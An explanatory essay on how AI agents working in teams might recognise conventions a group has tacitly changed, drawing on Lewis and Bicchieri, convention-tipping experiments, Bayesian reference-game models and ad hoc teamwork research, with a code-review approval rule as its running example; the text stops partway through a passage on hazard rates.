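# How AI agents should detect and respect conventions a group has tacitly renegotiated

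## What does it mean for a group to change its rules without saying so?

A group's working rules often change without any decision. Members start doing something new, nobody objects, and after a while the old rule no longer guides anyone. In a tacit change like this, one convention or norm replaces another through conduct and acceptance. An AI agent that works alongside people may keep following a written rule its colleagues have dropped, or, if it copies whatever it sees, may mistake a lapse for permission.

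A software team of five people works with an AI agent that writes and reviews code. The team's handbook requires two people to approve every change before its author merges it into the shared version of the program, but no software setting enforces the rule. Over a month, authors begin merging small changes with one approval, including a corrected error message, a renamed variable, and a four-line fix. Nobody objects. At the end of the month, the agent has a four-line fix of its own with one approval. Should it believe that the team now asks for only one approval on small changes, and should it merge the fix?

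The handbook does not settle this question, because a group can tolerate what its written rules forbid. *The Grammar of Society*, by the philosopher Bicchieri, describes a culture where bribing officials is illegal and many people personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. The month of merges does not settle the question either, because the same conduct can come from quite different expectations. The concepts of convention and social norm help to sort those expectations.

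### Convention

David Lewis published the standard analysis of convention in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which each person wants to fit in with what the others do and more than one way of fitting together would work. On his first definition, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. The fuller version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, also requires that there was another regularity people would have followed on the same terms, and that all of these facts are common knowledge in the group. Lewis's final definition allows occasional exceptions.

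Part of the code-approval rule has this structure. Suppose an author has one approval, and a colleague must decide whether to also read the change. The numbers below are illustrative. In each cell, the first is the author's payoff and the second is the colleague's.

| | Colleague gives a second review | Colleague leaves it at one |
|---|---|---|
| Author waits for a second approval | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
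| Author merges after one | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the author waits for a review that the colleague doesn't intend to give, the change sits idle. If the author merges while the colleague is halfway through reading, the colleague has wasted their time. Either matching pair is an equilibrium because neither person gains by switching alone. The author's best choice depends on what they expect the colleague to do. If *p* is the probability that the colleague will give a second review, waiting has an expected payoff of *p* and merging has one of 1 − *p*, so merging is better when *p* is below one half. If the team does better with two reviews, so that each person's payoff in the top-left cell is 2, the expected payoff of waiting is 2*p* and merging is better only when *p* is below one third.

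Lewis also explains how such expectations can form without words. Two people who must meet every week at first make an appointment each time. After some weeks at the same place and hour, they say only that they will see each other next week, and later they turn up without saying anything. They are relying on precedent, and each new meeting adds to it. In the same way, a team can move from requiring two approvals to requiring one.

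Precedents are ambiguous, though, as Lewis's example of a dropped telephone call shows. Yesterday I called you, the line failed, and I called back. Today you call me and the line fails. We could read yesterday's case as showing that I always call back, or that the original caller does. Only a series of varied cases can distinguish the two readings. A merge with a single approval is ambiguous in the same way. It might be an instance of "small changes need one approval", "this author's changes need one", or "anything goes on the day before a release".

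Lewis thinks someone who has missed a change of convention has a strong reason to catch up. He imagines a Welsh speaker who wakes, like Rip Van Winkle, to find that the neighbours have spoken another language for twenty years, and who would try to conform "with the utmost urgency". An agent that still works from last year's handbook may be in that position, and it may have little time to notice. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, point out that conventions tend to persist for a long time and then change quickly, so adoption of the new one follows an S-shaped curve. Written Spanish, for example, preferred "sólo" over "solo" for almost a century and then switched back swiftly in the 2010s.

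### Social norm

The payoff table leaves something out. A second review costs a colleague half an hour and protects everyone who depends on the program, so each member may be glad of the reviews and still prefer that somebody else did them. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that govern situations like this, where people's interests partly conflict. In Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of the same book, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members know that the rule exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it provided that they hold two kinds of expectation:

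- an empirical expectation, that enough others do follow it;
- a normative expectation, that enough others think one ought to follow it, and perhaps may sanction those who do not.

A team member can expect colleagues to do something without expecting them to approve of it, or the reverse. For example, someone may expect colleagues to merge small changes after one approval but also to disapprove of the practice, much as a driver may expect others to speed while disapproving of speeding. Merge records are direct evidence of what colleagues do, but only indirect evidence of what they approve of.

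Bicchieri also argues that a norm can exist without being followed. It exists as long as enough people would follow it if their expectations were met, but they follow it only when those expectations are met. Members also differ in how many others they need to see complying before they do. The two-approval norm could therefore survive a month in which hardly anyone followed it, and return as soon as two or three people started giving second reviews again.

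In her account, a norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. With her payoffs, two people who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets nothing, so each person does better by defecting whatever the other does. For people who follow a norm of cooperation and expect others to follow it, mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome. Once that expectation fails, they go back to the original game and defect. The team's merge record would look the same in either case. The five members may have accepted a new rule, moving from one workable arrangement to another that suits them for small changes. Or each may have stopped reviewing because the others seemed to have stopped, which leaves everyone with 1 instead of 3 under a practice the group never accepted as a rule.

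Much research on artificial agents sets this distinction aside. Ye and Zino use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably. So do Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, who state that their simulated agents have no rules, values or sanctions. They describe two strands of work on groups of agents, one that treats norms as explicit rules with enforcement and one that treats them as regularities that emerge from repeated interaction. The code-approval case involves both, since an emerging practice conflicts with an explicit rule. A simulation in which agents converge on a new behaviour is good evidence about how practices spread, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent could tell that the group approves of a practice.

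### Common knowledge and sanctions

All five people may have noticed the single approvals and be content with them, without anyone knowing that the others have noticed or are content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls a fact mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. In one of the entry's examples, each student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but may think that nobody else knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but they can then all act on the fact together.

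A remark at the team's morning meeting ("we only need one on the small ones, right?") followed by nods would also make the change common knowledge. When a change is tacit, nobody makes such a remark. The nearest substitute is conduct everyone can see, such as a merge that appears in a channel which everyone reads and knows the others read. It is doubtful that a group ever reaches common knowledge in the strict sense, which requires endless levels of knowing what others know, and some critics of Lewis reject that condition altogether. Lewis remarks that people rarely hold expectations above about the fourth order. For the agent's purposes, two or three levels are probably enough: members accept the practice, they expect the others to accept it, and they expect the others to expect this of them.

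Sanctions are the other source of evidence. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines them as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) lists praise, status and reputation as positive sanctions and ridicule, shaming and ostracism as negative ones, and notes that penalties at work are often informal ones outside any contract, such as gossip or blacklisting.

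The lack of objections is weaker evidence of a changed rule than it might seem. Bicchieri observes that groups may not enforce a social norm at all, and colleagues may also have missed the merges or judged a typo not worth a quarrel. Sanctions matter even less for a pure convention, because people already lose out when they fail to coordinate. Lewis notes that the highway patrol punishes people for driving on the wrong side of the road, but that they would keep to the correct side without it. (His critic Margaret Gilbert holds that conventions are more closely linked to what people ought to do than this suggests, and others add that breaking a convention characteristically draws some reproach.) Disapproval of someone who follows the old rule is much stronger evidence of a change than silence when someone breaks it. For example, the agent might request a second approval for a spelling correction,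 and a colleague might answer, a little impatiently, that nobody does that any more.

### Five things that look like a tacit change

The simplest case is an isolated breach. In a team that requires two approvals, someone merges a small change with one at six in the evening because everyone else has gone home. Bicchieri expects mistakes and some opportunism even where a norm is healthy, and these do not threaten it. The next few small changes show whether the rule has changed. After a breach, they go back to two approvals. If the author asks for the missing review the next morning, it is even clearer that the merge was a breach.

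In a one-off exception, the group permits a departure from the rule because of a particular circumstance. For example, the website is down, and the author writes that one approval will have to do tonight. Norms apply to kinds of situation, and people recognise conditions that suspend them. Bicchieri takes the need to justify a departure as a sign that one still regards the others' expectations as sound. So the agent should check whether single approvals continue on quiet days and whether authors still give reasons for them. When merges with one approval no longer come with an explanation, they are probably no longer one-off exceptions.

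In a team of five, one member's habit can fill a merge log with single approvals, so an agent should check who wrote the changes and how the other four handle their own. Bicchieri's test for a habit is whether the person would carry on regardless of what everyone else did, as most people would keep brushing their teeth if others stopped. An engineer who has always thought second reviews a waste of time meets that test, so the engineer's conduct gives little evidence about the group, though it may still start a change. Leibo and colleagues argue that no individual can shift what counts as appropriate among strangers by acting alone, whereas one person's actions can have a large effect among family and friends. A team of five falls somewhere between those two cases.

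Totals can hide a split into subgroups. If 40 per cent of small changes go through with one approval, all five members may sometimes skip the second approval, or two of them may always skip it. Ye and Zino give a parallel from the Netherlands, where Protestants wear the wedding ring on the right hand and Catholics on the left, so a national average would describe neither group. In the team, the two people who build the web pages might have settled on one approval while the three who run the database keep to two. Sorting the merges by author, reviewer and part of the program would reveal the split, and changes that touch both parts would show whose rule prevails there. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so each subgroup can have its own, and the agent may have to follow both.

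Gradual neglect is the hardest case to tell apart from a change of rules, since it can involve every member on ordinary days with no excuses given. Philosophers disagree about how to describe it. Gilbert imagines a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, which few people still send. By Lewis's definition the convention no longer exists, because people have stopped conforming to it. Gilbert and others disagree, because people are still supposed to send the notes. An agent can get useful evidence from how people respond when somebody brings up the old rule. A colleague who replies "sorry, yes, I'll look now" still accepts it, while one who is puzzled by the request probably does not. Evasion also suggests that people still recognise a rule. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a starving people who mended their leaking roofs at night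 so that nobody could offer help and so create a debt. They never openly broke the norm of returning favours, and their efforts to avoid it showed that it was still in force. An engineer who splits a large change into six small ones to escape the second review gives the same kind of evidence. Even open acceptance can mislead, because most members may privately reject a practice but wrongly believe that the others accept it, which is known as pluralistic ignorance.

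A real tacit change would leave a different pattern. Several authors would merge with one approval on ordinary days and across the whole program, nobody would apologise, and reviewers would plan their time assuming small changes won't need them. What members tell a newcomer is especially good evidence. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local calls used to cut off after three minutes, and new residents learned from others or by experience that the original caller rings back. Lewis allowed that a regularity can be more or less conventional, and a team may spend weeks partway between two rules.

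### From evidence to action

An agent can weigh such observations using Bayes's rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) presents in odds form. The odds of a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the team now requires only one approval for small changes, rather than that the old rule stands and people sometimes slip. If an unchallenged single-approval merge has probability 0.8 under the new rule and 0.2 under the old, the ratio is 4. One such merge brings the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent, and three bring them to 64 to 9, or 88 per cent. This calculation assumes the merges are independent, so three by one hurried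 engineer on the same afternoon should count for less.

The agent has three separate tasks. The first is to notice that conduct has changed. The merge record may be enough to show this, since single approvals were rare in spring and are common now. The second is to judge whether the new practice counts as the group's rule, which takes evidence about expectations, such as excuses, reactions to a request for a second review, and what colleagues tell a newcomer. The third is to decide how to act, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who else relies on the written rule. A mistake in a four-line fix to the code that charges customers can do more harm than one in a four-line fix to an error message, and an auditor who counts on two approvals has had no part in the team's change of practice. The agent might therefore be nearly certain that the team has moved to one approval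 and still have good reason to wait for a second on the payment code. With the error message, it might be quite unsure of the rule, but asking for another review would take only ten minutes.

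## How do human groups change a convention in practice?

To notice a tacit change, an agent needs to know what one looks like in a record of behavior. Laboratory experiments help because researchers can log every choice, from a group's first attempts to agree to the point where it drops one practice for another. In most of these experiments, players choose names for pictures. Any name would do and the players care only about matching each other, so the results apply more directly to conventions than to social norms such as the two-approval rule. Many of the experiments stop once a convention has formed, and only a few follow a group as it abandons one.

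### Pacts between two people

In a repeated reference game, a speaker and a listener look at the same set of pictures, and the speaker describes one for the listener to pick out. Each picture comes up several times. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) used twelve tangrams, abstract figures that have no ordinary names. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the findings from these games. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after three to six repetitions, say only "martini". People who missed the start of the conversation often cannot follow the short version. Researchers now also use such games to test language models with human partners.

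A short label is a sign that the speaker has evidence of being understood, since repetition alone does not explain the shortening. Hupet and Chantraine (1992) asked people to describe the same targets repeatedly for an imagined partner who would read the descriptions later, and the descriptions stayed as long as before or grew. In experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, speakers shortened their descriptions even when the listener could not speak and the speakers learned only whether the listener had chosen correctly. Their descriptions stayed long when the listener kept making mistakes.

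Brennan and Clark (1996) also found more hedges, such as "sort of", in early rounds than in later ones. Developers would show much the same pattern if they at first explained why they were merging a change with one approval, and later did so without explaining.

Brennan and Clark use the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between two people on how to describe something. In their experiment, speakers first had to identify a shoe among unrelated objects, so they could just call it "the shoe". When the other objects were also shoes, they switched to "the pennyloafer". Many kept saying "the pennyloafer" after the original objects came back, even though "the shoe" would have been enough again. A team may likewise keep a practice after the reason for it is gone. If it drops second reviews during a hectic release, it may never resume them, so an observer can learn more from the weeks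 after the release than from the release itself.

Pacts are specific to the partners who made them. In an experiment by Metzing and Brennan (2003), listeners took longer to find an object when a familiar partner dropped the agreed term for it, but a new partner's different term did not slow them in the same way. A natural explanation is that listeners expect a familiar partner to have a reason for the new wording, such as meaning a different object. Hesitation can therefore reveal an unstated pact, but a newcomer is badly placed to test for one this way. If nobody hesitates when an AI agent that has just joined a team uses the wrong term, its colleagues may not have expected it to know the right one.

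Speakers make the same distinction. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the listener after six rounds with someone who had not heard the earlier conversation, speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. Listeners misunderstood only about 2.3 per cent of the time overall, so the speakers had judged well how much each partner needed. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) had pairs play a game in which they had to choose matching colours. When a player who already had a convention joined a beginner, the new pair formed a convention faster than pairs of beginners did, but it differed from the experienced player's old convention.

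### Telling a partner's habit from a community's convention

If people start afresh with each partner, it is unclear how a community comes to share a convention. Hawkins and colleagues compare three answers. With complete pooling, a person ignores who said what and uses all the evidence to form one set of expectations for everyone. With no pooling, the person keeps separate expectations for each partner and learns nothing from one about the next. With partial pooling, the person assumes that partners may differ but draw their habits from a shared set, so learning about one partner tells the person something about the others.

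Their model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), works out partial pooling in three steps.

The first step models the speaker's uncertainty about which system of meaning, *φₖ*, partner *k* is using. The speaker chooses words that work well on average across the possible systems, with a penalty for length. Suppose each of two words has a 55 per cent chance of meaning the target to this listener and a 45 per cent chance of meaning the only other object. One word alone misleads the listener 45 per cent of the time. Both words together mislead only if both have the wrong meaning, which happens about 20 per cent of the time. About half the time they contradict each other and the listener has to guess, which does less harm than a false belief. So the speaker starts with the longer description.

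The second step is learning. After each exchange, the speaker updates by Bayes's rule on the observations *Dₖ* from that partner:

P(*φₖ*, *Θ* | *Dₖ*) ∝ P(*Dₖ* | *φₖ*) × P(*φₖ* | *Θ*) × P(*Θ*)

Here *Θ* describes the community, including what is typical and how much members vary. The first factor on the right measures how well a system of meaning explains what this partner did. The second measures how common that system would be in such a community, and the third measures how plausible that kind of community was to begin with. As a partner's system of meaning becomes clearer, the speaker can drop the extra words.

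In the third step, the speaker combines the evidence from all partners to update *Θ*, which then sets the speaker's starting expectations for the next stranger. One partner's odd usage has little effect on *Θ*, because a personal quirk explains it well enough. When several partners share the usage, a community convention becomes the better explanation.

The difference matters for anyone reading a merge log. Suppose the agent wants to predict whether the fifth member of the code-review team will merge a small change after one approval. It first estimates the probability at 25 per cent, then sees twelve such merges by other members. For simplicity, assume that three merges are enough to establish what an author normally does. The numbers are illustrative.

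| | Before | Twelve merges by one author | Three merges by each of four authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Partial pooling | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Complete pooling | 25% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In the partial-pooling row, *Θ* is the share of people who follow the new practice. The agent's prior belief about it counts as much as two observed authors, the weight that Hawkins and colleagues use in their simulations, and is split here into 0.5 for the new practice and 1.5 for the old. Each author the agent observes adds 1 to the practice that author follows. One author following the new practice gives 1.5 out of 3, or 50 per cent, and four give 4.5 out of 6, or 75 per cent. Nine more merges by the same author don't change the estimate, because the agent already knew what that author does. If the prior counted as much as ten authors, the two results would be 32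 and 46 per cent. The right weight depends on the group. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people may generalise more readily in a tight-knit community than in one with many novices and a high turnover. They also note that the model could include an extra layer for subgroups, which the agent would need if the web developers and the database engineers had adopted different practices.

To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online and put them in 23 groups of four. Each person played a reference game with the other three in turn, sixteen trials with each, always with the same four tangrams. A coloured avatar identified the current partner. Descriptions got shorter with each partner but longer again when the partner changed, which a model with complete pooling does not predict. The first description for each new partner also got shorter over the course of the game, which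 a model with no pooling does not predict. People who were not currently paired also increasingly used the same words.

Practice might explain part of this, since people could get better at describing tangrams. Hawkins and colleagues reply that different groups ended up with different labels, and that general skill would not make the members of one group agree on a particular word. This is reasonable evidence for transfer within a group, though Hawkins and colleagues accept that an experiment with filler trials would test it better.

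These groups were forming conventions, and nobody tried to overturn one. The model allows for some change by giving older observations less weight. In most of the simulations, an observation's weight is multiplied by 0.8 each trial, so something seen ten trials ago counts for about a tenth as much as something seen just now. An agent with this kind of memory would gradually follow a team that had changed its convention, but it would not conclude at any particular moment that the team had switched.

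### How agreement spreads through a group

Garrod and Doherty (1994) had players describe their positions in a maze, either in isolated pairs or in small communities whose members kept changing partners. According to the review *The emergence of consensus*, communities of up to ten people agreed more slowly at first than the pairs, but their way of describing the maze then became more stable and led to more successful exchanges. Early disagreement in a team may therefore be a stage on the way to a firm convention. Fay and colleagues (2010), whose work Hawkins and colleagues describe, saw a gradual change in a small experiment with four groups of eight people who communicated by drawing. People mostly started over with each of their first few partners, but with later partners they increasingly opened with drawings that had worked before.

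*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) describes a naming game played in larger groups. In each round, a computer showed two players the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Then each played with somebody else. Players didn't know how many people were in the game or how many of them they could meet, and nobody was paid for agreement across the whole group.

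The outcome depended on who could meet whom. In some groups of 24, each person played only with the same four neighbours. Where those neighbours formed a ring, some groups reached a 50 per cent success rate as early as round 4, but none had got above 75 per cent after 25 rounds, and no name spread to more than 45 per cent of players. Groups in which each person had four randomly chosen neighbours stalled in the same way. Where anyone could meet anyone, players matched less often at first, but one name had spread to more than 60 per cent of them by round 12 and became universal between rounds 20 and 22. Groups of 48 also reached full agreement when they mixed freely.

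A player in one of the stalled groups could match nearly every partner and still be wrong about what the wider group did. An agent that reviews code with the same two colleagues every day could make a similar mistake. Agreement among people who rarely work together may be harder to observe than agreement among close partners, but it is better evidence of a general convention.

### When a minority overturns a convention

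Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, let a convention form and then tried to overturn it. They put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30, whose members again named a face in changing pairs. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers added confederates who used a different one whatever the others did. Such people are called a committed minority, and the critical mass is the smallest share of the group they must make up to overturn the convention.

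The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent. When the minority was below 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. When it was between 25 and 27 per cent, final adoption ranged from 72 to 100 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

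A quarter of a group can be enough to change a convention because people judge from a short run of encounters. Centola and colleagues predicted 80 per cent of choices by assuming that players remembered roughly their last twelve encounters and picked the name most likely to succeed. Such a player switches after meeting the new name at least seven times in twelve. If only the confederates use the new name, the binomial probability of this in any twelve encounters is about 0.4 per cent when they are 20 per cent of the group, and about 1.4 per cent when they are 25 per cent. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so small differences at the start can grow. It takes a larger minority to move people with longer memories, though in the model it stays well below half.

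Centola and colleagues stress that the threshold is not always 25 per cent. Earlier models of the naming game put it near 10 per cent, and *The emergence of consensus* cites a range of 10 to 40 per cent when people differ in how committed they are. In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, the threshold falls sharply if the committed members move about and meet new neighbours, and in many configurations even a small minority wins eventually. Some of the minorities that failed in the laboratory might therefore have succeeded with more time or a different arrangement of neighbours. Shymanski and colleagues also cite evidence of similar tipping in populations of language models. A threshold measured in groups of 20 to 30 gives little guidance for a team of five, where one person is 20 per cent and two are 40.

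For an observer, whether use of a new convention is growing matters more than how common it is. In a group where 21 per cent are committed to the new name and 6 per cent of the rest have adopted it for now, about 26 per cent of choices go to the new name, but the old convention is safe. A group with a committed minority of 26 per cent looks the same on the first day but is about to change. The difference shows in what the uncommitted players do next. In the failed attempts, some switched and later went back, while in the successful ones converts accumulated. In the code-review team, the equivalent sign is whether members who have tried merging with a single approval go back to getting two.

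*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied something closer to a social norm, and none of its participants worked for the researchers. The experiment divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, most of them with 20 members. In every period, each student met another at random and chose blue or green. Blue paid better at first, so everybody settled on it. Then students' payoffs changed, one student at a time and in random order, so that they would earn more from green. If two students who met chose different colours, both paid a penalty, which was larger for a student whose colour few others had chosen. The first students to leave blue therefore paid the largest penalties, even when nearly everyone wanted to leave.

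The point at which it pays to switch follows from the incentives. Suppose a share *q* of the group has moved to green, a student would gain *b* from green, and the penalty for a mismatch is *p* times the share of people on the other colour. A student who picks green meets someone on blue with probability 1 − *q* and then loses *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)². For blue it is *pq*². The difference is *p*(1 − 2*q*), and green is the better choice once *b* exceeds it, which happens when

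*q* > 0.5 − 0.5 *b*/*p*.

If the benefit of switching is 40 per cent of the maximum penalty, the society tips to the new convention once 30 per cent of its members have switched. If the benefit is only 14 per cent of that penalty, 43 per cent of members have to switch first.

Somebody has to move before that point, at a loss. In the model, people do so if they believe their own move will make the change happen sooner. Someone who expects to speed it up by *s* rounds has a personal threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + *s*)*b*/*p* and will go first if that threshold is zero or less. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that *s* averages 1.73 with a standard deviation of 1.91. On those figures, more than half of people who prefer green would go first in a society with a 30 per cent threshold, but only about 1 per cent would in a society with a 43 per cent threshold.

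| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
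| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model predicted 23 of the 24 outcomes in the first four conditions, and change became rare when the threshold was above about 35 per cent. When players could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, especially after losing money to a mismatch, even though the practice they were enforcing no longer suited them. So a sanction shows that a norm is still in force, but it is poor evidence that the members want it.

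The conditions in the lower five rows all have the baseline's tipping threshold of 43 per cent. One added a payment for early movers, and the others mainly changed what players could expect of each other. A single poll, which showed players what the others wanted, was enough to tip five societies out of six. Faster news of what others were doing hardly helped, and it reduced the number of attempts, apparently because would-be pioneers saw at once that nobody was following.

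### Change by decree and change from below

*The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) traced 2,541 changes in English and Spanish spelling and verb forms through about five million books published between 1800 and 2008. In 23 cases, the Royal Spanish Academy had prescribed a new spelling, such as "cuando" for "quando". In 900, American dictionaries had promoted forms such as "center" but could not impose them. The remaining 1,618 changes had no regulator behind them. In nearly all of these, writers slowly came to prefer one of two equivalent subjunctive endings for a Spanish verb.

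Amato and colleagues fit all three kinds with one equation. Each year a small share *c* of writers stick to one form regardless. Of the others, a share *g* follow the authority, and the rest copy whatever is in print in proportion to how common it is. If *n* is the share of the new form, and committed writers favour it, then

*n*(next year) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*) *n* + (1 − *c*) *g* *E* + *c*,

where *E* is 1 if the authority backs the new form and one half if it is neutral. The distance to the final level shrinks each year by the factor (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*). For the Academy's reforms, the best fit has *g* at 0.2, so half the remaining distance disappears in about three years. For the dictionaries *g* is 0.02, and it takes about thirty. For the subjunctive endings *g* is practically zero and 0.5 per cent of writers are committed, which gives about 140 years.

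A decree also gives a change a clear date. Use of the Academy's spellings shifted sharply in the year of the reform, for common and rare words alike, while use of the dictionaries' spellings changed more smoothly and at different times. Even so, the Academy's new spellings already had an average share of 42 per cent that year, which suggests that the Academy was partly confirming a change writers had already begun.

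The speed of a change does not identify its cause. The accented "sólo" spread without regulation for most of its history. With 2 per cent of writers committed to it, its fitted curve completes half the change in about thirty years, the same as for the dictionary spellings. In the equation, a weak authority and a small group of committed users can produce the same speed. The cause of the later return to "solo" is also unclear. Ye and Zino suggest that US keyboards may have encouraged it, but Amato and colleagues note that the Academy withdrew the accented form in 2010. An agent that sees its team's practice shift in a single week should look for a message from a manager before concluding that the change was tacit.

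The Spanish verbs also show that writers who prefer the older ending tend to use both, while those who prefer the newer one seldom use the older one. When people switch from one practice to another but not back, the group is probably adopting the new practice, even if most of its conduct still follows the old one.

Authority works less well when people have more to lose by complying. Ye and Zino recount that the Manchu government began trying to abolish footbinding in China in 1665. For more than two centuries, the official ban was a poor guide to what people did, because a family that stopped alone damaged its daughter's chances of marriage. At the start of the twentieth century, the vast majority of women in northern rural counties still underwent footbinding. The practice then disappeared within about thirty years.

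### What the laboratory leaves out

Players in a naming game don't mind which name wins, but members of a real team may be proud of a rule or have suffered from its absence. Centola and colleagues expect such attachments to add resistance. When they built a bias towards the old convention into their model, the critical mass rose only slightly, but they did not test this with people. Players also don't have to justify a name. *Network structure shapes consensus dynamics through individual decisions* reports that people kept trying new responses for longer when a shared label had to fit the causal structure of a story. A review rule has to fit the facts about which changes break the program, so a team may also experiment for longer than players naming a face, and an observer should expect more false starts.

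The stakes in the laboratory experiments are small and affect only the players. Andreoni and colleagues paid their students about 36 dollars on average, and the worst result of two players choosing different colours was a smaller payment. Players also inherited a practice without a written statement of it, and no auditor outside the group relied on one. The experiments therefore don't measure how long people hesitate before departing from a written convention, or whether they think they need someone's permission to do so.

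The players were also equals. Hawkins and colleagues set aside differences in power and status, although a junior member may do most of the adapting. Position can matter a good deal. *The emergence of consensus* describes an experiment by Kearns and colleagues in which 36 people in a network had to agree on a colour but preferred different ones. They succeeded in 57 per cent of trials when the preferences were spread at random, and in 89 per cent when a well-connected minority shared a preference. On Twitter, the markers that became standard for quoting other users also came from active, well-connected people. Two single-approval merges by the head of the code-review team may change the others' expectations more than ten by its newest member, and an agent that only counted merges would miss this.

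Private dissent is the hardest missing information to recover. Andreoni and colleagues told everyone in their experiment how and how fast preferences would change, to rule out pluralistic ignorance. In the baseline societies, the old practice survived after nearly everyone had come to prefer another, and a record of choices alone would have hidden the disagreement. Their VoxEU column, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, concedes that outside the laboratory it is difficult to know whether a norm reflects what people currently think. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* adds that norm change is often neither gradual nor conscious, so even a group's members may be unable to say when it happened.

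## How can an agent notice that its teammates have started behaving differently?

An AI agent that joins a working team has to infer its colleagues' conventions from what it sees them do. Computer scientists study this problem as ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent cooperates with teammates without having been able to train or agree a strategy with them. Peter Stone and three colleagues set it as a challenge for the field in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three defining assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates, it cannot change how they make decisions, and everyone shares a common goal, though some may also have their own. Its example is drop-in football, where strangers form a team on the spot.

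Most of this research also assumes that teammates never change. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the teammates have mostly been simple hand-written programs or trained programs that no longer learn. In a smaller body of work, teammates switch behaviour partway through a task. These experiments are directly relevant to whether an agent can notice a change, but they can't show whether a group accepts the new behaviour as a rule, because the teammates have no views about what anyone ought to do.

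### Inferring a teammate's type

Many methods start from a list of types. A type is a behaviour pattern a teammate may be following, written as the probability of each action in each situation. The agent gives every type a starting probability, watches the teammate act, and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. It then plans its actions around the types that now look likely.

*Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, presents an algorithm called PLASTIC that is built on this idea. The agent learns models of earlier teammates, then identifies which model best predicts its new team's behaviour. It adapted quickly to more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot football.

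Bayes's rule can be too harsh when none of the models is exactly right. It permanently eliminates any model that gave zero probability to an action the teammate takes even once, however well that model predicted everything else. PLASTIC instead multiplies each model's probability by 1 − *η* × loss, where the loss is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the observed action, and *η* is at most 0.5. One bad prediction can therefore at most halve a model's probability before the agent rescales them all.

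### Why a long history delays the agent

Suppose the agent in the code-review team considers two types. Under the old convention, an author merges a small change after a single approval with probability 0.1, as an occasional lapse. Under the new convention, the probability is 0.8, because authors still sometimes get a second review. The agent starts with even odds. Each merge with two approvals multiplies the odds for the old convention by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Each merge with one approval multiplies the odds for the new convention by 0.8/0.1, or 8.

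After 30 merges with two approvals, the odds for the old convention are 4.5³⁰ to 1, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1. Now the team switches, and every merge has a single approval. The agent comes to favour the new convention after *n* of them, where 8ⁿ is greater than 4.5³⁰:

*n* > 30 × ln 4.5 / ln 8 = 30 × 1.504 / 2.079 = 21.7

The agent needs 22 single approvals in a row to reverse its belief. After 300 double approvals, it would need 217. PLASTIC's gentler update makes the reversal slower, with the agent needing 28 single approvals instead of 22 when *η* is 0.5.

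The agent's arithmetic is right if a single convention explains the whole record, but the agent never considers that the first 30 merges followed one convention and the next 22 followed another.

### Expecting change: the hazard rate

The agent can allow for change with a hazard rate, *h*, which is the assumed probability, at each step, that another convention replaces the current one. If *p* is the agent's probability for the new convention after one merge, its probability just before the next merge is

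*p′* = (1 − *h*)*p* + *h*(1 − *p*).

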